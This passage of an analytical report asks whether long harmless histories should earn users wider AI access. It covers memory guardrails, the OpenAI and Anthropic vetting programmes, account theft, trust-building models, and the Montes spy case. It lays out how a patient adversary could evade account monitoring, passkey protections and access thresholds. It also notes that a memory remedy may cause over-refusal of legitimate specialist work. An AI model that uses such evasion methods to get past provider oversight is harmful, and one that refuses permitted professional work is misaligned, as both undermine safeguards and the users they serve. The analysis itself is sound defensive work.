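In tests on GPT-4o mini, which gave harmful responses 23.1% of the time without memory, the remedy cut the rate from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem. On a test of how well the assistant used its memories, MemOS and MemU scored about as well as before, while A-Mem's scores fell by 19% to 37%, depending on the measure.

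With the reminder, two of the three rates fell below the rate without memory, so it probably made the model more cautious in general as well as correcting for the memories. That could be a problem for real professionals. The check's instructions are to flag memories that make a request seem professionally necessary, or that establish a job which makes it seem appropriate. For an honest security worker, those memories should count in favour of an answer. The published tests measure harmful responses and the use of memories, but not how often the remedy makes a model refuse legitimate specialist work.

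Filtering memories by relevance can keep a model from using helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues required a close match in meaning between a memory and the question, leakage between subjects fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A milder filter might be worth having, since it could stop trust in one subject from spreading to another. But it would do little against an adversary whose past conversations were on the same subject as the harmful request, because those memories would pass the filter.

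Memory can also make a model more careful. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them separate from ordinary memory, and it still makes limited use of context for safety when a user turns memory off. In deliberately difficult tests that spread the signs of risk over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

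So far, OpenAI uses the summaries only for those dangers, but it says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The summaries could help with a turned insider who had mentioned a grievance or a plan in an earlier conversation, but an infiltrator who had only asked for help with code reviews would have given the system nothing to put in a summary.

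## What AI companies check before they widen or narrow access

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that a long clean history gets a user more help. Both run programmes for people who want wider access, and both mostly ask applicants for things they can't produce by chatting, such as an identity document or proof of what an organisation does. Neither company publishes its whole assessment, so months of good behaviour might still count.

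Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a strategy of "selective access", in which the two companies sell their strongest models widely but keep the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. This also gives the companies a say in which defenders get the best tools.

### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer obstacles in security work, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme. Members still had to follow the usage rules, which forbid stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

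In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, with a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest ones. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the levels with an example. When a user asks for code that demonstrates a published security flaw, the ordinary model refuses and offers safer alternatives, but it writes the code for a member with trusted access. If the user then asks to test the code on a live server, that model declines even for a member. The special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, builds a tool for attacking live targets and tries it on a local test service.

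OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and not much more capable. An adversary who got into the top tier would therefore mainly gain access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems and for developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception.

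OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that Blue, a tier that an individual can join, greatly increases the help a user can get. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary safeguards and 90% with Blue. For simulated attacks on a network, the rate rose from 8% to 66%.

Astra, OpenAI's most dangerous general model, is more restricted. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced security abilities first, followed by Blue members. By late November, Blue members were still waiting and could use Astra only with the standard safeguards. Only Red access reduced its refusals, so a verified individual usually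 has no more access to Astra than an unverified user.

OpenAI discloses some of its checks. Individuals need a paid plan and must be at least 18. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they also go through a government ID check and bank-style "know-your-customer" checks. An outside company, Persona, does the verification. Organisations complete a similar business check with Persona, and OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks". In its final decision, OpenAI also weighs the intended use, "risk considerations" and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

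The vaguest item is the "trust signals" around a user. OpenAI said in April that risk depends partly on them, but it didn't define the term. Biometric Update gives one example, device health, which usually means whether a device is up to date and free of signs of tampering. The signals could also include the age of an account or its past use. OpenAI says its support staff can't give details of the checks behind a decision, so applicants who are turned down can't learn from them which signals were used.

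Keeping the checks secret makes it harder to tailor an application to them, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to notice. OpenAI recently found what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It removed the affected Blue members' access, apologised, and told them to apply again.

### Anthropic's one model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for vetted security workers and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards seem to interfere little with ordinary scientific work, so most people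 have no reason to apply for Mythos.

Security workers apply through the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that depend on the tier:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
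| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. Waiting six months before applying wouldn't obviously help an adversary, because an infiltrator with a genuine passport and security job could apply on the first day and might have an answer by the third day.

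Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

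When AI companies decide on access, they do give weight to a long history, provided it was built outside the AI system. Such a history is harder to fake than a run of harmless conversations, which comes entirely from the user, because registries, certifying bodies and clients each keep their own records of a firm. It is less useful against someone whose career is real, and some vetted defenders have committed crimes.

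An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, says an organisation might not get access if its main business isn't defence or if Anthropic can't confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation together with the US government.

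Some requirements depend on the applicant's word. For Red Team Access, an organisation attests that it runs background checks on staff and controls the devices they use. A false attestation would presumably be grounds for removal if someone discovered it.

### Biology and Google

Biology programmes follow the same pattern, though fewer details are public. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to vetted organisations. OpenAI checks the institution, reviews the proposed use and continues to monitor members, who may get help with dual-use work that the ordinary safeguards block. Researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

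SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, used the BioTIER benchmark to test Astra with its safeguards active. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%, which gives biologists some reason to apply for wider access.

Google is harder to compare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes checking users' identity and trustworthiness. But it is a research plan, not the rules of a running programme, so it doesn't establish what Google's customers have to show.

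### What counts, and whether a clean history does

The next table separates what OpenAI and Anthropic say they consider in their cybersecurity programmes from what they leave open.

| Evidence | OpenAI (Daybreak) | Anthropic (Cyber Verification Program) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID for individuals, business check for organisations | Photo ID for individuals, business registration details for organisations |
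| Employer or organisation | Asks about it; weight undisclosed | Required for the two upper tiers, with detailed proof for Red Team Access |
| Purpose | Planned work and intended use | Description of the work; main business and end customers also matter |
| Device | Device health and, for individuals, a hardware key; how it judges health is undisclosed | Organisations attest to controlling their devices in the two upper tiers |
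| Past flags | Can narrow access; effect on an application undisclosed | Violations can narrow or end access; effect on an application undisclosed |
| Long clean history | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI comes closest to rewarding a record in its February announcement, which invited teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities to apply for funding. But teams earned that record through work in the outside world, and OpenAI offered credit for its services, not wider access.

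A clean history could still matter unofficially. A reviewer at either company might look through an applicant's account before granting access and find six months of code reviews reassuring. An applicant with a record of harmless security work could also describe that work more convincingly. OpenAI doesn't define its trust signals, so they could include account history. The documents don't support the claim that these companies run a trust score like the one Hu and colleagues designed, but they don't rule it out.

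If behaviour on the platform really plays no part in access to these programmes, an adversary gains little from patiently building trust. They would instead need the right documents and employment, which a genuine professional already has and a stranger would find difficult to get.

### Taking access away from suspicious users

The application programmes start from the help everyone gets and add to it when a user supplies evidence of being trustworthy. A guardrail can also start from there and remove help when there is evidence of risk. Hu and colleagues use a single score to do both, which is why harmless messages could offset later offences. The companies seem to keep the two processes more separate.

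Astra is the clearest example of narrowing access. OpenAI trained it with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. At this setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use security requests it would normally answer. OpenAI trained a similar setting for biology. It also gives its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users, to catch abuse they would miss with less.

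OpenAI reviews and restricts accounts through what it calls actor-level enforcement. When an account passes a risk threshold, an automated system examines it more closely, and in some cases a person does too. Repeated attempts to chain exploits and a pattern of escalation towards harm can both count against a user. OpenAI may then monitor the account more, move it to stricter settings, cut off its access to advanced cyber or biology capabilities, or ban it.

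If the security account from the opening example and an account opened yesterday both have no flags, a system that only narrows access gives them the same help. Six months of good behaviour bring no extra access, which removes the reason to wait. But the system doesn't catch an adversary who has waited anyway, because a harmless record doesn't trigger the stricter setting. The first harmful request faces the ordinary restrictions, and monitoring may use the narrower context that OpenAI provides for users it has no reason to suspect.

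Narrowing access in response to a user's behavior works better against people who probe the system repeatedly, because someone who tries 20 versions of a forbidden request creates evidence each time. It may also help against an attacker who splits a task into parts, if the monitor can detect that the parts belong together. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

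A clean record could still help a user in a system that narrows access, depending on how the company measures risk. If the company measured the share of an account's messages that were suspicious, 1,300 harmless messages would hide a few bad ones. Counting suspicious messages instead would avoid this, but it would also flag busy professionals, who send the most borderline requests. OpenAI says that it uses a variety of signals and that its thresholds differ between products, but it doesn't say which of these methods it uses.

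OpenAI accepts that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and will flag some real defenders. It may prompt a flagged user to apply for trusted access, which gives an honest researcher a way to explain themselves, but an infiltrator with good documents could also apply. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the flag would count against the application.

Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs records to see this, so it generally requires programme members to let it retain data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. A monitor that could read only the last 30 days of messages couldn't compare a user's request in the seventh month with messages from the first five months, though flags and summaries might be kept longer than the messages.

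### Stolen and resold accounts

Wider access makes an account more attractive to steal. OpenAI lists "compromised trusted identities" among the threats it planned for with Astra, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that model access was already being resold illegally.

OpenAI's main answer is a stronger sign-in setting, described in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), that turns off passwords and requires passkeys or physical security keys. A passkey is a secret stored on a device. When the user signs in, the website sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the secret, and the website checks the signature without receiving the secret. The signature works only for the real website's address, so a fake sign-in page can't collect anything useful.

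Many passkeys synchronise between a person's phone and computer, so copies exist. Individual Daybreak members therefore need at least one physical key whose secret nobody can copy. When a member registers the key, OpenAI checks signed information about its model to make sure it is real hardware, not software imitating it. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply.

The setting also disables account recovery by email and text message, so an attacker can't use the common tactic of taking over someone's email and requesting a password reset. OpenAI's support staff can't restore access either. A member who has lost every sign-in key can use a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. An honest member who loses the recovery key too may lose the account permanently.

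These measures should stop a lot of theft by phishing or leaked passwords. They are weaker against malware that copies login sessions, as happened to Claude users in August, because the user has already passed the passkey check by then. OpenAI shortens sessions to limit how long a stolen one stays useful and alerts users to new logins, but a thief with a copied session may never trigger an alert because they don't need to log in.

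A passkey can't establish who is at the keyboard either. Biometric Update distinguishes the identity check, which connects a real person to an account, from the hardware key, which protects that account at later logins. OpenAI learns from the check that a person with a certain document controls the account that day. At each later login, it learns that whoever is signing in has a registered key and can use it. The login looks the same if the owner has given the key to a friend or sold it with its PIN.

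Selling a physical key is slow because the seller has to deliver it, and one key can't serve hundreds of buyers at once as a leaked password can. A member could avoid that trouble by signing in personally and passing on other people's requests. OpenAI bans resale, sharing and this kind of relaying, but the sign-in system can't detect relaying because the rightful owner is signing in. The evidence would have to come from how people use the account, such as requests that concern several unrelated companies or arrive around the clock.

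A passkey also doesn't show what its user intends. An infiltrator can use their own key every day, and an insider who turns malicious keeps the same key.

### Access shared across an organisation

Vetting is harder when the applicant is an organisation, because the AI company vets the organisation but many people then use the access. Anthropic tells an organisation's staff not to apply separately. On its Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user automatically, so an employee may get reduced safeguards without showing Anthropic an identity document. The employer's own hiring checks then have to screen that employee.

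The higher tiers have stricter controls. Anthropic limits the number of users and, in its developer console, counts every administrator towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default and lets administrators turn it on for particular roles or projects. These controls reduce the number of people who could misuse the access or have it stolen, if the administrators are careful and honest.

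Organisations can also meet OpenAI's sign-in requirement by attesting that their single sign-on system resists phishing. This is sensible for a large company with a security department, but it means OpenAI relies on the company's statement, whereas it checks an individual member's key directly.

Software also gets access, usually through an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and a passkey offers no protection because nobody signs in. Anthropic currently makes Defense Access members replace these keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting them for that tier on December 15, 2026. It recommends having programs prove where they are running to receive a temporary credential. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key would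 not work from the thief's own computer.

Even when a company has good security, its traffic can reach the provider as one stream. OpenAI lets business customers attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional, and without it, one employee's harmful request is mixed in with their colleagues' ordinary work, and the employee benefits from the clean record those colleagues built.

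## When building trust pays for an attacker

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact value of a clean record. It is easiest to use with odds. If one account in 1,000 is hostile, the odds of hostility are 1 to 999, and new behaviour changes them like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a hostile user behaves this way ÷ chance that an honest user does)

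When hostile and honest users are equally likely to behave in some way, the ratio of those likelihoods is 1, so seeing that behaviour, however many times, doesn't change the odds that a user is hostile. If an adversary mimics honest users perfectly, the provider learns nothing about their intent from even ten years of good behaviour.

A long record is still reassuring on average, because many people who misuse AI systems don't wait. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts, of which 949 belong to honest users, 50 to impulsive abusers and 1 to a patient adversary, so 5.1% are hostile. If six months are enough to expose all the impulsive abusers and the provider bans them, 950 accounts remain and about 0.1% are hostile. But the patient adversary is still there, and the chance that a randomly chosen account is theirs has risen slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 950.

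Banning abusers can also reduce their number much more than it reduces the harm they would do. If each of the 50 impulsive abusers would cause one unit of harm and the patient adversary 200, banning the 50 cuts the number of abusers from 51 to 1 but the total harm only from 250 to 200. If the provider then gives all 950 remaining users wider access, the total benefit exceeds the harm only if the harm from one misuse is less than 949 times the benefit to an average honest user. That is probably true of help with server settings, but probably not of help with a dangerous pathogen.

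Real adversaries make mistakes, so a long clean record can be some evidence that a user is honest. If an adversary has a 95% chance of getting through each month without a visible slip, and honest users never slip, six clean months multiply the odds that a user is hostile by 0.74, and five clean years multiply them by 0.05.

Honest users sometimes trigger false flags. Suppose 10% of honest security workers do so within six months, while a careful adversary avoids every borderline request and triggers none. A record with no flags then raises the odds that a user is hostile by about 11%. A provider that gave its widest access only to users with such records would favour cautious users, and adversaries have more reason than anyone else to be cautious.

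### What waiting costs

An attacker deciding whether to wait has to consider how much each account costs to keep, how many to run in parallel, how likely the provider is to catch each one, what the help is worth, and what they could get without waiting. Waiting pays in money terms if

S × (V − A) > n × m × c

V is the value of the help a trusted account would get, and A is the value of the best help available elsewhere. The attacker keeps n accounts for m months at a monthly cost of c each, and S is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Success gains the attacker only V − A, because an attacker who fails can still use the alternative.

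If a subscription costs $20 a month, holding one account for six months costs $120. The table shows how many accounts an attacker would need for at least a 90% chance that at least one survives and gets the help, assuming that the provider catches each account independently.

| Chance that the provider catches each account | Accounts needed | Cost over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $120 |
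| 50% | 4 | $480 |
| 90% | 22 | $2,640 |
| 99% | 230 | $27,600 |

Even if a detector catches nine accounts out of ten, a criminal group could easily afford the subscriptions. But assuming that accounts are caught independently overstates the attacker's chances. If accounts share a payment card, a device or a writing style, catching one can expose the rest, in which case the twenty-second account adds much less than the first. Where wider access requires an identity document, the attacker also needs a different person's document for each account, which could cost far more than the subscriptions.

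The attacker's alternatives can matter more than any of these costs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, without earning trust or risking an account. Suppose help from a trusted account is worth $10,000 to the attacker and help from an open-weight model is worth $9,000. With 22 accounts and a 90% chance of success, waiting gains the attacker about $900 on average over using the open-weight model, but costs $2,640. If the open-weight model can't help at all, the same plan gains about $9,000. The open-weight model is also available today, and a better one may appear during the six months of waiting.

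Patience makes most sense for an attacker who needs something only a restricted model can provide, since someone who only wants cheap access can buy a stolen account. If attackers reason this way, patient adversaries will be rarer than impulsive ones but will tend to want more dangerous help.

Even the $120 may overstate the attacker's cost. Ordinary customers pay $20 a month because the service is worth at least that much to them, and an adversary with a job, a degree course or a small business can use it for the same things. An infiltrator who actually works in security would have asked for the code reviews anyway. An adversary with no such work could have a program send ordinary questions, which would take little effort after the first day.

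Good conduct is usually more expensive in a market than in a conversation with an AI system. An honest seller of used phones has to buy a real phone and post it, and loses money by admitting that the battery is worn. Good behaviour can separate honest people from dishonest ones if it is harder or more expensive for the dishonest, but asking an AI system a harmless question is about equally easy for everyone.

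An adversary who waits gives up the misuse they could have committed in the meantime. A fraudster who could make $500 a month from an untrusted account would lose $3,000 by behaving well for six months. Someone with a single goal loses only time. A waiting period therefore burdens people who want many small harmful favours more than people who want one large one.

### Behaving well while little is at stake

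The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must repeatedly decide whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy. The other party can show reliability only through actions, and the importance of the decision varies from one round to the next. An enemy who lies about something trivial gains little and loses the chance to be believed later, so the enemy tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile.

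Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage secret sources of intelligence, also describe early trust-building followed by exploitation as typical of reputation models. An AI user is in a better position than Sobel's enemy, who must wait for an important question to come up, because the user can ask for harmful help as soon as the system trusts them enough.

The computer science paper *Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) calls it a "lag" attack when someone cooperates for a time and then cheats. Kerr and Cohen's "reputation lag" is different and refers to the delay before a victim notices. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) simulated an online market of 100 users in which 10 attackers behaved normally for 50 transactions and then began to cheat. They tested EigenTrust, an algorithm that rates each user based on other users' ratings and gives more weight to ratings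 from trusted users.

When the attackers worked alone and cheated every time, their scores fell steadily, but when they colluded, their scores rose and then fell. EigenTrust failed against two subtler schemes. In one, colluding attackers cheated only about half the time, and in the other, some of them sold good products while giving honest sellers bad ratings. In two further schemes the scores swung up and down, and Suzuki and colleagues suggest a platform could use these swings as a warning sign.

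An AI provider that scores users itself needn't worry much about attackers praising one another, so the lone attackers are the closest comparison. EigenTrust caught them only because they kept cheating after their scores began to fall. A patient adversary who stopped after one harmful answer would produce no such decline.

One response to Sobel's problem is to raise the stakes gradually. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure of each other and jointly decide how much to risk. They begin with little and risk more the longer the relationship lasts. This is meant to get a bad partner to cheat early, when cheating does little damage.

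Whether an attacker waits depends heavily on how fast access grows. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain that if a manager raises a worker's responsibilities quickly, a dishonest worker would rather wait until there is more to gain. Their model gives a rough limit on how fast access can grow before waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose an attacker values a success next month at 99% of the same success today. If access grows by more than about 1% a month, betrayal is worth more next month than today, so the attacker waits. At 1% a month, access takes nearly six years to double. For a less patient attacker, who values next month's success at only 90% of today's, the limit is about 11% a month. Any benefit from ordinary use while waiting lowers both limits.

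A provider that gave new accounts very little and opened almost everything in the seventh month would far exceed either limit and would tell patient adversaries exactly how long to wait. A slower schedule would tempt more of them to reveal themselves early, but honest users would spend years with less help than they needed.

Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the most efficient arrangements, unlike when partners can renegotiate. This suggests that a provider might learn more from a fixed schedule than from one it revises whenever a user has behaved well for a while. But starting small can only expose people who gain something from a small betrayal. If an adversary wants one complete procedure and has no use for a tenth of it, no schedule will tempt them to cheat early.

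Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested gradual trust in a laboratory experiment with people. A "sender" chose to place no, low, medium or high trust in a "receiver", who then either honored the trust or kept the gains. In the basic version, a sender who gave no trust got 24 points. Betrayal reduced this to 20 points at the low level and to zero at the high level, so starting with low trust was much safer than starting with high trust.

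The researchers then compared this game with one in which senders could choose only no trust or high trust. The gradual game produced higher joint payoffs in just one of four comparisons. In that one, some receivers were computers programmed always to betray, and senders gained relatively little from trusting. In the other three, most senders were willing to trust straight away, and the gradual steps made no difference or held back cooperation.

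Most users of an AI system are honest, so these results are a reason not to make everyone earn trust in steps. But a sender in the experiment could lose at most 24 points in a round. A provider has a much stronger reason to limit its help at first when a betrayal could do far more harm than delaying an honest user, and it can limit the delay by applying the steps only to dangerous subjects.

### New names and short records

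An attacker who has ruined one reputation may be able to start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can change names freely. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but a person who changes names looks exactly like a newcomer.

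If a group trusted newcomers, people could cheat, change their names and cheat again. Nojoumian calls this a "re-entry" attack. The group can prevent it by treating newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". This discourages cheating because a cheater who takes a new name has to go through the same bad treatment again.

This arrangement also disadvantages honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable alternative does significantly better. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, the best achievable average is about 0.95 points per person per round, compared with 1 point when names are permanent. The loss is small for the group, but it falls mostly on newcomers.

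An AI provider can limit new accounts' access for a period. This deters someone who wants to misuse the system repeatedly, because they have to go through that period again after each ban. It is much less effective against an adversary who wants only one answer and is willing to go through the period once.

Charging money for each new name has a similar weakness. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy people feel the loss of a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor people do. A fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and returning under new names would keep the poor out. A subscription works like such a fee, and $120 over six months would deter a student far more than it would a well-funded criminal group.

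Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who somebody is and issues them only one identifier for each service. A blind signature lets the intermediary certify the identifier without seeing it, so neither it nor the service can connect the account to a name. A ban would then last, and an attacker could run 22 accounts only by using 22 people's identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. That may be too optimistic now that people sell access to their accounts, but the remedy would still make parallel accounts more expensive.

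An attacker may not even need a new account if the provider ignores old conduct. Suppose the provider looks only at the last six months. A user who misuses the system and keeps the account will have a clean record after six months of good conduct, and can then misuse the system again. This is a slow version of the on-off attack, in which an attacker alternates between good and bad conduct.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that limited records can lead sellers to repeatedly build and exploit a reputation, even when buyers are fully rational. A buyer who can tell that a seller is still rebuilding a reputation can safely trust the seller, because that reputation is not yet good enough to be worth exploiting. These purchases improve the record, and a later buyer who sees only the recent part of it trusts the seller and is cheated.

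In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, building a reputation and then exploiting it brings no advantage. A seller has a public score that changes slowly, and can switch between honesty and lying without penalty. Over time, the seller earns at least as much by holding the score at one well-chosen level, because any credibility lost in a cycle has to be rebuilt. Cycles do bring an advantage in their simulations when demand is seasonal, because credibility is then much more valuable at some times than at others. A patient adversary is an extreme case of this, with no use for trust for six months and all of its value coming on one day.

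The same model gives a formula for how much a score flatters someone whose lies often go unnoticed. If a seller lies about a fraction u of the bad products, and the platform detects each lie with probability g, the score settles at

(1 − u) / (1 − u + g × u)

A seller who lies half the time should have a score of 0.50. If the platform detects 30% of lies, the score is 0.77, and if it detects 10%, the score is 0.91. A platform that knew its detection rate could calculate the true rate of lying from the score. This would be difficult for an AI provider, which seldom learns how much misuse it missed. The correction also wouldn't lower a patient adversary's perfect score before the first harmful request, because they have told no lies for the platform to miss.

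Keeping bad records for longer than good ones makes trust slower to rebuild. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) reach the same rule by a different argument, for markets where average quality is low and sellers change over time. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to AI users, most of whom are honest, but the rule would still hinder a user who alternates between good and bad conduct.

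### When losing trust is a deterrent

An attacker with something to lose may decide not to attack at all. In Hua and Watson's game, a person who cooperates receives a benefit b in every round, and one who betrays receives a single larger benefit x, after which the relationship ends. If the person values each round at a fraction d of the one before it, cooperating for ever is worth

b + db + d²b + … = b / (1 − d)

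Cooperation can last only if x, the gain from one betrayal, is no larger than this sum, the value of the trust that the betrayal destroys.

Suppose an account's owner gains $20 a month from ordinary use, after paying for the subscription, and values each month's gain at 99% of the previous month's. Continued use of the account is then worth $20 / (1 − 0.99), or $2,000, so a betrayal that loses the account benefits the owner only if it is worth more than that.

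That calculation assumes that the provider always notices the betrayal and that the owner can never come back. If the provider has only a 50% chance of noticing, the expected loss falls to about $1,000, and at 5% it falls to $100. If a banned user can build an equally trusted account for $120 in six months, they lose little more than that money and time, however valuable the access was. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat of a ban would then deter only betrayals worth less than about $60 plus the expected loss from the delay.

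Nojoumian derives a similar condition for online sellers and proposes to satisfy it by giving extra trust to those who have been in the market longer. A seller who cheats and returns under a new name loses this bonus and has to rebuild it, which takes five steps in Nojoumian's example. Cheating stops being profitable once the trust lost during those steps is worth more than the extra profit from cheating.

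This should work on a seller who wants to stay in business, but it could help a patient adversary, because the bonus rewards them for waiting. As Nojoumian writes the formula, a long-standing member receives the bonus even in a round in which they cheat, so their score doesn't fall if the bonus is as large as the penalty. Nojoumian suggests a separate safeguard against lag attacks, under which a fully trusted person who cheats loses much more than others would. But the larger loss would still only deter someone who wants to be trusted afterwards.

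In Hua and Watson's game, giving trusted users less access doesn't make them more loyal. The level of trust multiplies both the benefit of cooperating and the benefit of betraying, so it cancels out of the condition for staying loyal. A lower level only reduces the damage from a betrayal. An AI provider has more freedom than the manager in the game because it can adjust the two benefits separately. It could reward a long record with higher usage limits or faster service, which honest people value, without relaxing its refusals on dangerous subjects. This would give users more reason to keep the account without making it more useful for an attack.

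The condition can also stop holding without any warning in the account's record. A turned insider may have had good reason to protect an account for years, until a grievance, a debt or an offer of money made betrayal worthwhile. After an account takeover, a thief who paid a few dollars for the login risks only that money by misusing the account, because the rightful owner is the one who loses it.

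Deterrence is weakest when a single answer has catastrophic value. Even if detection were certain and the ban permanent, someone who would pay $1 million for one answer would have reason to hold back only if ordinary use were worth at least $10,000 a month to them. Someone who expects to die in the attack or go to prison for it has no use for future access to the account. A provider that detects the misuse a week later can close the account but can't take back the answer.

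## Documented cases of long trust before harm

Most of the evidence on how people win trust and later abuse it comes from spy agencies, software projects and security companies, where investigators have had years to reconstruct what happened. AI companies have published much less about the earlier behaviour of the accounts they ban. The cases below record how long trusted people went on doing harm and what others noticed along the way. They can't show how often patient adversaries use AI systems.

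### Ana Montes, recruited before she applied

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The main public account is the Defense Department inspector general's partly censored *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). In 1984 Montes was working as a paralegal at the Justice Department and studying at Johns Hopkins University. A fellow student who was secretly helping Cuban intelligence knew that she disliked US policy in Latin America and offered to introduce her to some friends. Over dinner in New York that December, she agreed to help them. She made a secret trip to Cuba in March 1985, applied to the DIA in June and started work there in September.

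Montes denied that Cuba had steered her to the DIA, but during plea negotiations her lawyer told the government that the Cubans had targeted her to apply there and had helped with the application. Either way, she was an infiltrator, because she wanted the job for its access to secrets.

Ana Montes gained the DIA's trust partly through a background check done before she became a spy. The FBI had investigated her in 1980 for her Justice Department job, and the people it interviewed called her loyal and very moral. That investigation later helped her qualify for a waiver, which gave her access to highly classified material in February 1986, before the DIA had completed its own background check.

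Montes did harm from early in her DIA career, passing secrets while her good work served as cover. She memorised intelligence so she never had to carry documents out of the building, searched the computer systems only for subjects she could explain as part of her job, and learned to keep her political views to herself. Her managers gave her high ratings and difficult assignments, and the intelligence community gave her one of its highest awards.

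The DIA had several chances to catch her:

- In 1986, an investigator asked about her loyalty after an official questioned it. She replied that she had a right to disagree with her government. She later said the interview had taught her to be more careful about expressing her opinions.
- In 1991, a routine reinvestigation found five colleagues and supervisors who spoke well of her. She admitted having given false information on her application. Reviewers had some doubts about her honesty but let her keep her access, partly because the deception was six years old.
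- In April 1996, a coworker reported her. He suspected that she was involved in a Cuban influence operation around the shooting down of aircraft belonging to the exile group Brothers to the Rescue. A DIA agent interviewed her that November and could not substantiate the allegation.

She also passed a polygraph test, and another reinvestigation, which ended in March 1997, raised no concerns. Repeated vetting gave her more chances to reinforce the mistaken belief that she could be trusted. In 1992 she requested her own security file under privacy law, photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans.

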